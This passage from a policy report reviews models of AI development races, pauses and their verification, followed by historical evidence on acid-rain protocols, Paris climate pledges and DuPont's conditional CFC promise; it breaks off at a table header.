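Na and Shin conclude that countries should negotiate early, while they still look alike, and that better scientific information may even do harm. Finus and Pintassilgo report, in a later working paper also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, that Kolstad (2007) and Kolstad and Ulph (2008) reached a similar conclusion with slightly different models. Kolstad and Ulph also considered countries that join an agreement before they learn the facts but decide afterwards how much to cut emissions.

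Finus and Pintassilgo show that the conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that the countries know the total benefit and are unsure only how it will be divided. Suppose instead that the rule in the two-state example is equally likely to bring both states a gain of 10 or both a loss of 4. If they sign before the study, each expects 3. If the study comes first, they sign only if it shows a gain, and each expects ½ × 10 = 5. Knowledge helps here because it cannot give the two states opposing interests.

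The other assumption is that winners cannot compensate losers. If the winner in the original example pays the loser 7, each ends up with 3 and both will sign even after the study. In the three-country example, cooperation produces 1.500 in total and the countries together need only 1.430 to stay, so there is enough to pay the two reluctant ones. With equal shares, nothing would be left over. This fits Finus and Pintassilgo's finding that differences between countries become an advantage once countries can compensate one another. Compensation can also take the form of shared knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

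Fujita shows that with four or more countries, a full agreement is unstable even before any country learns its share, if the others keep cooperating after one leaves. If the others instead cut back to what is best for each of them individually, the full agreement can hold for any number of countries. In that case, if side payments are available, it makes little difference whether countries negotiate before or after they learn their shares.

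Governments can already largely tell who would gain from a rule on AI. Both the government whose companies lead and the one behind it know that a cap on training would protect that lead. Neither knows how likely developers are to lose control of an advanced system, but the danger would fall on both, so learning more about it need not divide them. The likelihood also depends on what they do. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) found that this kind of uncertainty can increase participation in an agreement. In the paper's model, full cooperation is possible only when such uncertainty is present.

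Historical evidence also suggests that states need some knowledge before they will cooperate. In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation*, Radoslav Dimitrov (2003) distinguished knowledge of a problem's extent from knowledge of its cross-border consequences. States formed regimes where they understood the cross-border consequences, even when they did not know the problem's extent. This is compatible with the veil, because the two states in the example sign knowing that the rule is worth 6 to them jointly. If neither knew whether the other's conduct could hurt it, neither would have a reason to negotiate.

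### Knowing where a rival stands

Parties in a race may be uncertain about each other's strength, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when they find out. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams.

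Suppose there are two teams and neither knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(2e). If that figure exceeds 1, both teams choose full safety.

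If both sides' capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the follower must set its safety just below s − Δ to overtake, where s is the leader's safety level. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The follower gives up only if s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety at or below Δ/e to stay in front. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader runs a 70 percent risk of disaster to do so.

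In the third case each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Knowing the rival's capability as well can raise the risk further, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts corners even if both are very capable. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill counts for little, publishing capabilities lowers the risk compared with each team knowing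 only its own.

More competitors usually increase the risk, which is why Armstrong and colleagues favour merging projects. With e = 1 and μ = 2, for example, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race model in which the highest score would otherwise always win. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. A state that is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting its safety effort wins with probability 52 percent when m = 1, 65 percent when m = 6 and 99 percent when m = 50. States generally take more risk as m rises, because cutting corners on safety then does more to improve their chance of winning.

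States that learn about a rival then compete less if they discover a wide gap, but cut safety sharply if they discover a narrow one. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when m is below that. As luck becomes more important, two states that know they are level quickly become more careful, since neither can gain much by cutting safety.

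They also consider a race in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if several companies each ran a dangerous system. Each state's caution then puts only that state at a competitive disadvantage, while its rival gets part of the benefit. If the two states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, the formula for states that know nobody's capability gives 45 percent less safety than in the basic model, provided they were below full safety in that model.

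Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production in 1957, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States built rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Public information had a different effect in October 1957. The launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and set off no race.

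These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model. The states in the model have correct beliefs about the range of possible capabilities, whereas the Air Force was badly wrong. Building more missiles or launching a satellite early also differs from accepting a higher chance of an accident that harms everyone.

### When a pause is in a party's own interest

Armstrong and colleagues' model limits how bad a disaster can be. For a team with maximum enmity, it is no worse than a rival's safe win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that limit. It models two states that each choose whether to join a moratorium or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain. If a state that raced wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent. A safe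 win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe, where C can exceed 1.

Each state has two thresholds. Above the lower one it prefers to pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, their formulas give:

| Case | Cost C above which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost C above which it pauses regardless |
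|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When the harm from a catastrophe falls between the two figures, the states are in a coordination game, so a believable promise can lead them to pause. For example, if the harm is 1.2 and the winner's advantage is 1, as in the first case, two states will race whatever they promise each other. If they come to think the advantage is 0.7, a promise to pause could work.

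The case for racing to AGI treats AI development as a prisoners' dilemma and assumes that whoever first controls AI as capable as the best human experts could dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give reasons to doubt that assumption. They also argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race and increases several dangers, including preventive war.

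A promise is less useful when one state is well behind. In the winner-takes-all case with a small role for luck, a gap of 0.2 between the states and a loss of 2 from catastrophe, the leader prefers to pause whatever the other state does. The laggard races because its chance of winning is 12 percent if both pause and 38 percent if it races alone. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion".

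States would give up less under the modeled moratorium than under a real one. When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, safely and without delay, so neither gives up years of benefits as it would in a long halt. The paper argues that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cites opinion polls, open letters and government summits. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts the harm above the model's threshold.

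Developers can also slow down without stopping. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the speed of a racing firm. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both face a risk λ per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. When the two firms start level at the threshold and λ is the same everywhere above it, there are three possibilities:

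- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep moving at the pace of safety research, because racing pays better even if both do it.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a race by both firms is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both firms do better by pacing together, but a firm that slows down alone is safer only briefly before its rival passes it. A threat to race forever after any breach can sustain joint pacing. Faster safety research lowers both dividing lines, so it favours restraint as well as reducing the danger directly.

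Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its progress until it releases a model, so a firm that speeds up in secret can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a delay of at most 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. Pacing survives any delay when λ is 1 or more. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay.

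*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If neither can quickly see whether the other has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that know exactly where the safety threshold lies. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about the threshold, which reduced cooperation most in laboratory experiments. It also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. A firm that cared about harm to others would have more reason to hold back.

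### How long a pause can last

If two countries do stop, their computing power may keep growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that this limits how long an agreement can last. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up after the leader halts, because it gets most of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances and has less to absorb as the gap closes.

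If both countries halt and the follower later cheats, its models are no better than on the first day of the pause, but it has more chips to improve them with. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that begins one year into the pause then catches up in 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less time to detect the breach and respond, even though the visible gap has not changed.

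Gan then asks when monitoring can deter such a breach. In the example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breach is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and an open race is worth 1 to each. If the other country discovers the breach in time, it restarts development and both get 1. If the probability of timely discovery is q, cheating is worth q + 3.2(1 − q) on average, so monitoring deters it when q is at least 32 percent.

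As the time available for a response shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep q at that level. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
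|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect depends less on these choices, since any cheat with more chips can move faster. The effect matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, an agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would halt the effect.

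The example also depends on what counts as a successful breach. Gan assumes that the follower wins something decisive by passing the leader's frozen models. Yet even if the follower cheated from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader waited until it ended, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

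Greater danger can also weaken the agreement, contrary to what the other models might suggest. Gan's main example puts the chance of catastrophe in an open race at 40 percent, but the scenario behind the example implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, the leader would rather tolerate a breach than restart the race, so its threat to restart it deters nobody. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

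### Which uncertainty helps and which harms

| What the parties do not know | Model | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Which of them a rule will hurt | Na and Shin | Helps, if winners cannot compensate losers |
| Whether a rule is good or bad for all of them | Finus and Pintassilgo | Can harm |
| How capable any of them is | Armstrong and colleagues | Helps |
| How capable the rival is, when each knows its own capability | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Helps if a small lead nearly decides the race, harms if luck matters more |
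| Who will win, even when they know each other's capability | Emery-Xu and colleagues; Roussel and colleagues | Usually helps |
| Whether the rival is secretly advancing | Fudenberg and Koh; Gan | Harms |

The entries on a rival's capability and its secret progress conflict, because an inspector who checks whether a rival has paused may also learn how advanced it is. The models differ in what a party can do with that knowledge. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race choose their safety level once and have no agreement to enforce, so a team that discovers a close rival can respond only by choosing less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a breach, so earlier discovery makes cheating less attractive. Inspections are therefore most useful when they accompany an agreed limit and a credible response to breaches. They are safer if they show whether a developer has kept to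 the limit without revealing how close it is to overtaking its rivals.

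## Emission pledges on acid rain and climate

Europe's promises to cut the pollution that causes acid rain provide evidence of what governments did in practice, whereas formal models show what parties would do under stated assumptions. Researchers have decades of emissions data from countries that made the promises and countries that did not.

### The 30% club

In 1968 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued that rain and snow over Scandinavia were becoming more acidic and harming fish, largely because of sulphur from industry in Britain and central Europe. Isaksen writes in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018) that several governments doubted this until studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed it. In 1979, 32 countries and the European Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution and agreed to "endeavour" to limit air pollution.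 Byrne writes in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015) that the convention set no figures for sulphur because polluting states opposed them.

Ten of the convention's members went further in Ottawa on 21 March 1984, promising to cut their annual sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. They were Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, West Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Their declaration, which the Dutch government reprinted in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag betreffende grensoverschrijdende luchtverontreiniging over lange afstand* (1984), also called on the other members to join them. Time's *A treaty to curb acid rain* reported that the group soon became known as the "30% club" and hoped to pressure other nations.

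In Helsinki in July 1985, 21 states signed a protocol (a supplementary treaty) with the same percentage, base year and deadline as the Ottawa promise. Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, lists all ten Ottawa countries among them. The newcomers included Belgium, Italy, the Soviet Union and four of its allies. The protocol's terms were looser than Ottawa's because a country could cut the sulphur that crossed its borders instead of its total emissions.

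Britain, Poland and Spain, which had produced about 23% of Europe's sulphur emissions in 1980 (Wettestad 1996, *Acid Lessons?*), refused to sign. The United States stayed out too. A few days before the Helsinki meeting, a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government would join the club. According to Hansard, the minister William Waldegrave replied by citing Britain's own aim of a 30% cut by the end of the 1990s, several years after the club's deadline.

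The Ottawa declaration was a voluntary commitment. The Helsinki Protocol was binding in form. Its parties "shall reduce" their sulphur pollution, according to the text on InforMEA, a UN treaty database, but the protocol set no penalty for countries that failed to do so.

The same was true of the 1988 Sofia Protocol, in which countries agreed to hold their emissions of nitrogen oxides, another cause of acid rain, to 1987 levels by 1994. Two countries that disagreed about how to apply it only had to negotiate or find another method they both accepted. Spain ratified it in 1990, and by 1993 its emissions were 37% above the 1987 level, according to figures in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?* (Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines, 2003). The two protocols are therefore useful evidence of what pledges can achieve when there is no penalty for breaking them.

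### Who would have cut anyway

Wettestad reports that all 21 parties met the sulphur target and that their combined emissions fell by around 48%. Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden cut theirs by about 70%.

But several countries, most clearly Sweden, would probably have made large cuts without the promise. A 1983 survey of European policy, *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, found that Sweden had cut its sulphur emissions by more than 40% over the previous decade and already planned a further 30% cut by 1993. Sweden pledged the same percentage and deadline at Ottawa a year later.

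Five parties, all in the Soviet bloc, had still not reached the 30% target by 1989. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had made little progress, and East Germany's emissions had risen. They met the target only after communism and much of their most polluting industry had collapsed.

Britain did not sign the Helsinki protocol, but it had cut its emissions by 27% by 1989 and later by 37%, more than the protocol required. If it had signed, it would have been counted among the countries that met their pledges.

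### How a promise without penalties could work

*European acid rain* (Levy, 1993), which Wettestad considered the most thorough assessment of the convention up to then, describes how such promises might still change behaviour. Levy called the method "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that show how much each person has pledged to a charity drive. Every government had the same figure and deadline, so anyone could see which ones had joined. Governments that stayed out faced no sanction, but they had to keep explaining themselves to their neighbours and their own voters. The question in the British Parliament about the "30 per cent. club" is a small example of this pressure, although it did not persuade the government to sign.

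Shared research was the other part of Levy's explanation. Under the convention, governments jointly paid for a monitoring programme that collected emissions figures, measured the quality of air and rain, and modelled where pollution came down. Taking part led governments to look for damage at home, and those that found it had a reason to cut their emissions even if they cared little about Scandinavian lakes.

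A simple calculation shows why this could make such a difference. In Bratberg and colleagues' data, about a third of the nitrogen oxides that a participating country emitted came down on its own territory. Suppose it costs 40 to prevent a tonne of emissions, and the government believes each tonne does 90 in total damage. If a third of the damage is at home, preventing a tonne saves the country only 30, so the government does nothing. If new research raises the estimate to 150, the saving rises to 50, and the government will make the cut whatever other countries do.

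The 1983 survey found that governments' willingness to act generally depended on how badly acid rain had hurt their own countries. West Germany, a large emitter, gradually became one of the main advocates of cuts. *Time* reported in 1984 that people blamed acid rain for the slow death of a third of the country's forests. It is less clear how much the convention's research contributed to this change, because dying forests would have alarmed Germans even without an international programme.

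The evidence that public comparison influenced the laggards is also mixed. Britain signed the Sofia Protocol in 1988, and under a new sulphur protocol in 1994 it accepted a target of an 80% cut from 1980 levels by 2010. Levy's account would predict this. But Wettestad stresses that the European Community was making its own air pollution rules at the same time, and courts could enforce those rules.

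### Statistical tests of the protocols

To measure a protocol's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it. Most have used difference in differences, which compares the change in emissions among countries that ratified with the change among countries that did not. If emissions fell by 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, the estimated effect is a reduction of 10 percentage points. The method assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the protocol.

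That assumption is doubtful here, because countries that already expect their emissions to fall have the least to lose by signing. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to correct for this with data on 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They found that countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol had cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

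In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) used a longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. Emissions fell about 6% a year more in countries that had ratified the Helsinki Protocol than in those that had not. The difference shrank to about 3% a year once Aakvik and Tjøtta allowed each country to have its own underlying rate of change.

They then tested whether chance could explain a difference of that size by randomly assigning countries to 1,000 fictional protocols and measuring the "effect" of each. The test was inconclusive because whether the real protocol stood out depended on how they drew the fictional ones. The published version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta, 2011), also allowed each country's underlying trend to curve over time and no longer found a significant effect.

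Isaksen got a very different result, estimating that the Helsinki countries' sulphur emissions were 23% lower after five years than they would have been without the protocol, and 22% lower after ten. To estimate what each ratifying country would have emitted without the protocol, Isaksen used a weighted average of non-ratifying countries from around the world, chosen so that the average had followed a similar path to that country's emissions before the promise. Isaksen also left out Germany and the countries that the Soviet collapse had disrupted most.

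Isaksen also applied Aakvik and Tjøtta's method and found that their estimate was small mainly because they gave each country a separate trend. The starting date and the comparison group also explained some of the difference. Aakvik and Tjøtta started counting in 1986, the year after governments signed the protocol. Isaksen started in 1980, the protocol's base year, because governments might have begun cutting emissions as soon as they agreed on the 1979 convention.

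Suppose a country that signs a protocol emits 100 units in 1980 and cuts 4 units a year from then on, while a similar country that never signs stays at 100. If a researcher measures the protocol's effect from 1980, the signatory's emissions are 20% lower than the other country's after five years, which looks like a large effect. But a researcher who gives each country its own trend may treat a cut of 4 units a year as the signatory's normal path. If that researcher also measures the effect from 1986, the protocol seems to have changed nothing, because the signatory cut 4 units a year both before and after that date.

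When Isaksen moved the start to 1987, the year the Helsinki Protocol came into force, the effect became small and statistically insignificant. Isaksen acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may have been more inclined to ratify, which could also explain the figures.

It is hard to credit the 30% promise with Isaksen's result because the whole 23% gap had appeared by about 1985, when governments were only just signing the protocol and the Ottawa declaration was a year old. The estimate may show that the convention, its research and the negotiations around it reduced emissions, but it cannot show that the 30% promise reduced them further.

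The protocol's estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. Aakvik and Tjøtta compared the Helsinki countries with European countries that had not ratified, including Britain. If pressure from the club led Britain to cut its emissions, as Levy's account suggests, those cuts would lower the comparison group's emissions and shrink the protocol's estimated effect. This kind of test can therefore miss a promise's influence on countries that never made it. Isaksen reduced this problem by including countries from outside Europe and North America.

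Estimates for the Sofia Protocol agree more closely. *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?* (Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines, 2005) compared 23 European countries from 1985 to 1996 and estimated that ratifying the protocol reduced nitrogen oxide emissions by an extra 2.1% a year, or about 10% after five years and 19% after ten. Isaksen's estimates, from different data and a different method, are 11% and 18%. The choice of starting date matters less here because the participating countries' emissions showed no clear trend before 1987.

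| Study | Pollutant | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringquist and Kostadinova | Sulphur | 19 European countries, 1980–94 | None discernible |
| Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) | Sulphur | 30 European countries, 1960–2002 | None significant |
| Isaksen | Sulphur | Countries worldwide, 1970–2008 | 23% lower after five years |
| Bratberg and colleagues (2005) | Nitrogen oxides | 23 European countries, 1985–96 | 2.1% a year |
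| Isaksen | Nitrogen oxides | Countries worldwide, 1970–2008 | 11% lower after five years |

The result for nitrogen oxides rests on a small comparison group. In an earlier version of Bratberg and colleagues' study, that group had only seven countries, and three of them, Belgium, Greece and Poland, had signed the protocol but not ratified it in time. If signing alone led them to cut emissions, the real effect was larger than the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because the countries that ratified were much richer on average. Bratberg and colleagues adjusted for income, but rich countries may have had reasons to cut emissions that income figures do not capture.

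The evidence for an effect is thus more consistent for Sofia's freeze than for Helsinki's 30% cut. A demanding target may have little effect if the countries that accept it are already on course to meet it, while a freeze can have an effect if emissions would otherwise have risen.

### Whether non-binding pledges are bolder

Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, argued that governments will often promise more if the promise is not legally binding. A government wants to be confident that it can comply with a treaty before signing it, but it often does not know what cutting emissions will cost or whether its factories and farmers will cooperate. A nonbinding declaration allows it to set an ambitious goal and find out along the way.

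The main example is the North Sea. The countries around it had controlled pollution through treaty commissions since the 1970s, but progress was slow. In 1987 their ministers met in London and declared that they would cut the flow of nutrients and of the most dangerous substances into the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. In 1990 they raised the goal to 70% for mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins. The declarations had no legal force, but they came from ministers, set clear numerical targets and led to regular progress reports. The treaty commissions then turned some of the goals into binding rules.

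Most of the countries came close to halving the phosphorus they released, much of which came from sewage and detergents. They fell well short of their nitrogen target, because nitrogen comes largely from farms and is harder to control. Even so, the ministers had set much more ambitious targets than the treaty commissions had managed to.

Nitrogen oxides allow a more direct comparison, because governments made a binding and a non-binding promise about the same pollutant in the same year. The binding Sofia Protocol required only a freeze on emissions. Twelve of the European countries that signed it also separately declared, in a non-binding pledge, that they would cut emissions by 30% by 1998. The non-binding promise was more ambitious, as Victor and colleagues would expect.

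Governments found the 30% cut much harder to achieve than the Sofia Protocol's freeze on emissions. Bratberg and colleagues report that by 1994, 19 of the protocol's 25 parties had met the freeze, and the parties' total emissions were 9% below the reference level. But when Wettestad reviewed the figures up to 1993, only Austria, Denmark and Switzerland seemed reasonably on schedule for the 30% cut, with reductions of 15 to 20%.

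Even if countries miss a goal of cutting emissions by 30%, they could still reduce them more than under a freeze that everyone meets. These studies cannot show whether this happened, because they group countries by whether they ratified the protocol and do not separate out the twelve that made the declaration.

### Self-set targets under the Paris Agreement

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aimed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement is a treaty that obliges each country to submit a climate target and report on its progress. But each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so the targets themselves are voluntary commitments. Countries are supposed to submit stronger targets every five years.

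The UN Environment Programme measures the results each year. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2026* came out on 21 October, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the main figures. Warming will now exceed 1.5°C by more than a small margin. The table compares the cuts needed to minimize that excess with the cuts countries have promised, both measured from 2025 emissions.

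| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts needed | 18% | 45% |
| Cuts if countries keep their latest pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If countries kept their current pledges and then continued with similar efforts, warming would reach 2.6°C, only 0.2°C less and still 0.6°C above a 2°C limit. More of the shortfall therefore comes from weak pledges than from failure to keep them. If countries also met their longer-term net-zero pledges, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

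Some of these pledges require little further action. China has pledged to cut its emissions by at least 7% by 2035, which analysts consider easy to achieve, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Russia and Turkey submitted targets that appear less ambitious than their existing policies.

The regular reviews have not solved this problem. By September 2025, only 60 countries, with 63% of the world's emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, as Mail & Guardian reported in *Off target* (2025). No G20 country had strengthened its 2030 target. In the laboratory, too, reviewing pledges increased the amounts people pledged more reliably than their actual contributions.

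The American withdrawal shows that a measure of compliance can mislead. The United States had pledged to cut its emissions to 61% below 2005 levels by 2035 and had cut them by 17% when it abandoned the target. After it left the agreement, the UN's analysts stopped counting its pledge and used its current policies instead. The gap between the world's pledges and its policies then narrowed, although governments had made little overall progress in closing it. The warming expected if countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 report to 2.6°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the increase to the withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions.

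The Paris Agreement may still have had some effect. When governments adopted it, the UN Environment Programme expected existing policies to lead to emissions in 2030 that were 16% higher than in 2015. In its 2023 report, it expected a rise of only 3%. Some of that improvement may be due to the agreement, which encouraged governments to adopt climate laws and investors to expect them. Some of it is due to falling prices for solar panels and electric vehicles, which would have attracted buyers without the agreement.

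Researchers will struggle to separate these causes because almost every country joined, which leaves no good comparison group. Even the United States, which was leaving the agreement, is a poor comparison. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, but its administration was also cancelling clean-energy policies at home. It probably would have done so without the agreement, just as Sweden would probably have cut its sulphur emissions without the 30% club.

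### What governments knew when they pledged

By 1984, governments knew that sulphur caused acid rain and crossed borders, and they could see dead lakes and damaged forests. This fits Dimitrov's finding that states form agreements once they understand a problem's cross-border consequences, even if its full extent is unclear.

They did not know how much sulphur the environment could tolerate, and the 30% cut was not based on an estimate of that. They first based their targets on "critical loads", the amounts that ecosystems can absorb without harm, in the 1994 protocol. A 30% cut was far too small by that standard. Wettestad notes that even if Britain achieved its 80% cut, its emissions would be about 50% above the ideal level.

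Not knowing the threshold ruined cooperation in the chip game. It did less harm with acid rain, where governments chose a round-number target and most exceeded it. One likely reason is that damage from acid rain increases gradually with emissions. Each tonne a country cut did some good, partly at home. In the chip game, each expensive chip cost the player who gave it much more than it returned to them.

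Governments also knew roughly how to cut sulphur and could check on each other. The Ottawa declaration called for energy saving and the best economically feasible technology, and the joint monitoring programme compared reported emissions with air and rain measurements. Later difficulties with nitrogen oxides suggest that such knowledge matters. Sulphur comes mainly from large fixed sources such as power stations, whereas nitrogen oxides also come from millions of vehicles.

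By 2015, scientists understood the cause of climate change at least as well as they had understood acid rain in 1984. They were less sure where its most dangerous thresholds lay, such as the point at which an ice sheet begins to decline irreversibly. The limits of 1.5°C and 2°C were political choices informed by science, and the risks increase with every fraction of a degree, both below and above them. The cost of replacing fossil fuels was also uncertain. Monitoring remains imperfect too, since the UN's estimate of emissions in 2025 is too imprecise to show whether they are rising or falling.

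But sulphur and carbon dioxide differ most in who benefits from a cut. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, wherever it is emitted. Suppose again that preventing a tonne costs 40, and that a country suffers 2% of the world's climate damage. It gains by acting alone only if a tonne does more than 2,000 worth of damage worldwide. In the earlier sulphur example, where a third of the damage fell at home, the threshold was 120. Better evidence of harm can therefore persuade a reluctant country to cut sulphur much more easily than it can persuade one to cut carbon dioxide.

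Frontier AI could resemble either acid rain or climate change. If research showed that a developer's models were likely to cause a disaster in its own country, that country's government would have a reason to restrain the developer whatever rivals did. If the danger came mainly from the combined progress of many developers, each government would gain little from acting alone, and pledges would be as hard to rely on as they have been for carbon emissions.

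## Company and government promises on ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1975 the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making one of its best-known products if scientists showed that it was harmful. By contrast, governments that pledged to cut sulphur and carbon dioxide chose a target and a date.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals, in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift slowly up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet rays that can cause skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and a DuPont vice president told Congress that the idea was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor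 (1990).

### A promise with a condition

In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that "some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting ozone. *Du Pont: A Case Study in the 3D Corporate Strategy*, a critical account, quotes the advertisement. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* (Smith, 1998) quotes a firmer version that DuPont gave Congress, saying it "will stop production" if "credible scientific data" showed that people could not use a CFC without a threat to health.

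DuPont did not say who would decide whether the evidence was reputable. It also did not say whether well-supported predictions would count or only measured damage, how large the hazard had to be, or how soon production would stop. This left DuPont, which owned nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, to decide whether its own promise required it to stop.

Congress took a different approach in 1977, authorising the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone in the 1980s, stresses in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that this spared the government from proving harm conclusively. The same evidence could therefore justify regulation under the law while DuPont maintained that its own condition had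 not been met.

DuPont also urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results of research that the industry was funding (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The company's promise may have made waiting look safer by implying that it would act on whatever the researchers found.

### What scientists found and what DuPont did

The table combines dates and estimates from Smith, Benedick, and Maxwell and Briscoe.

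| Date | Ozone loss as scientists then understood it | DuPont's position |
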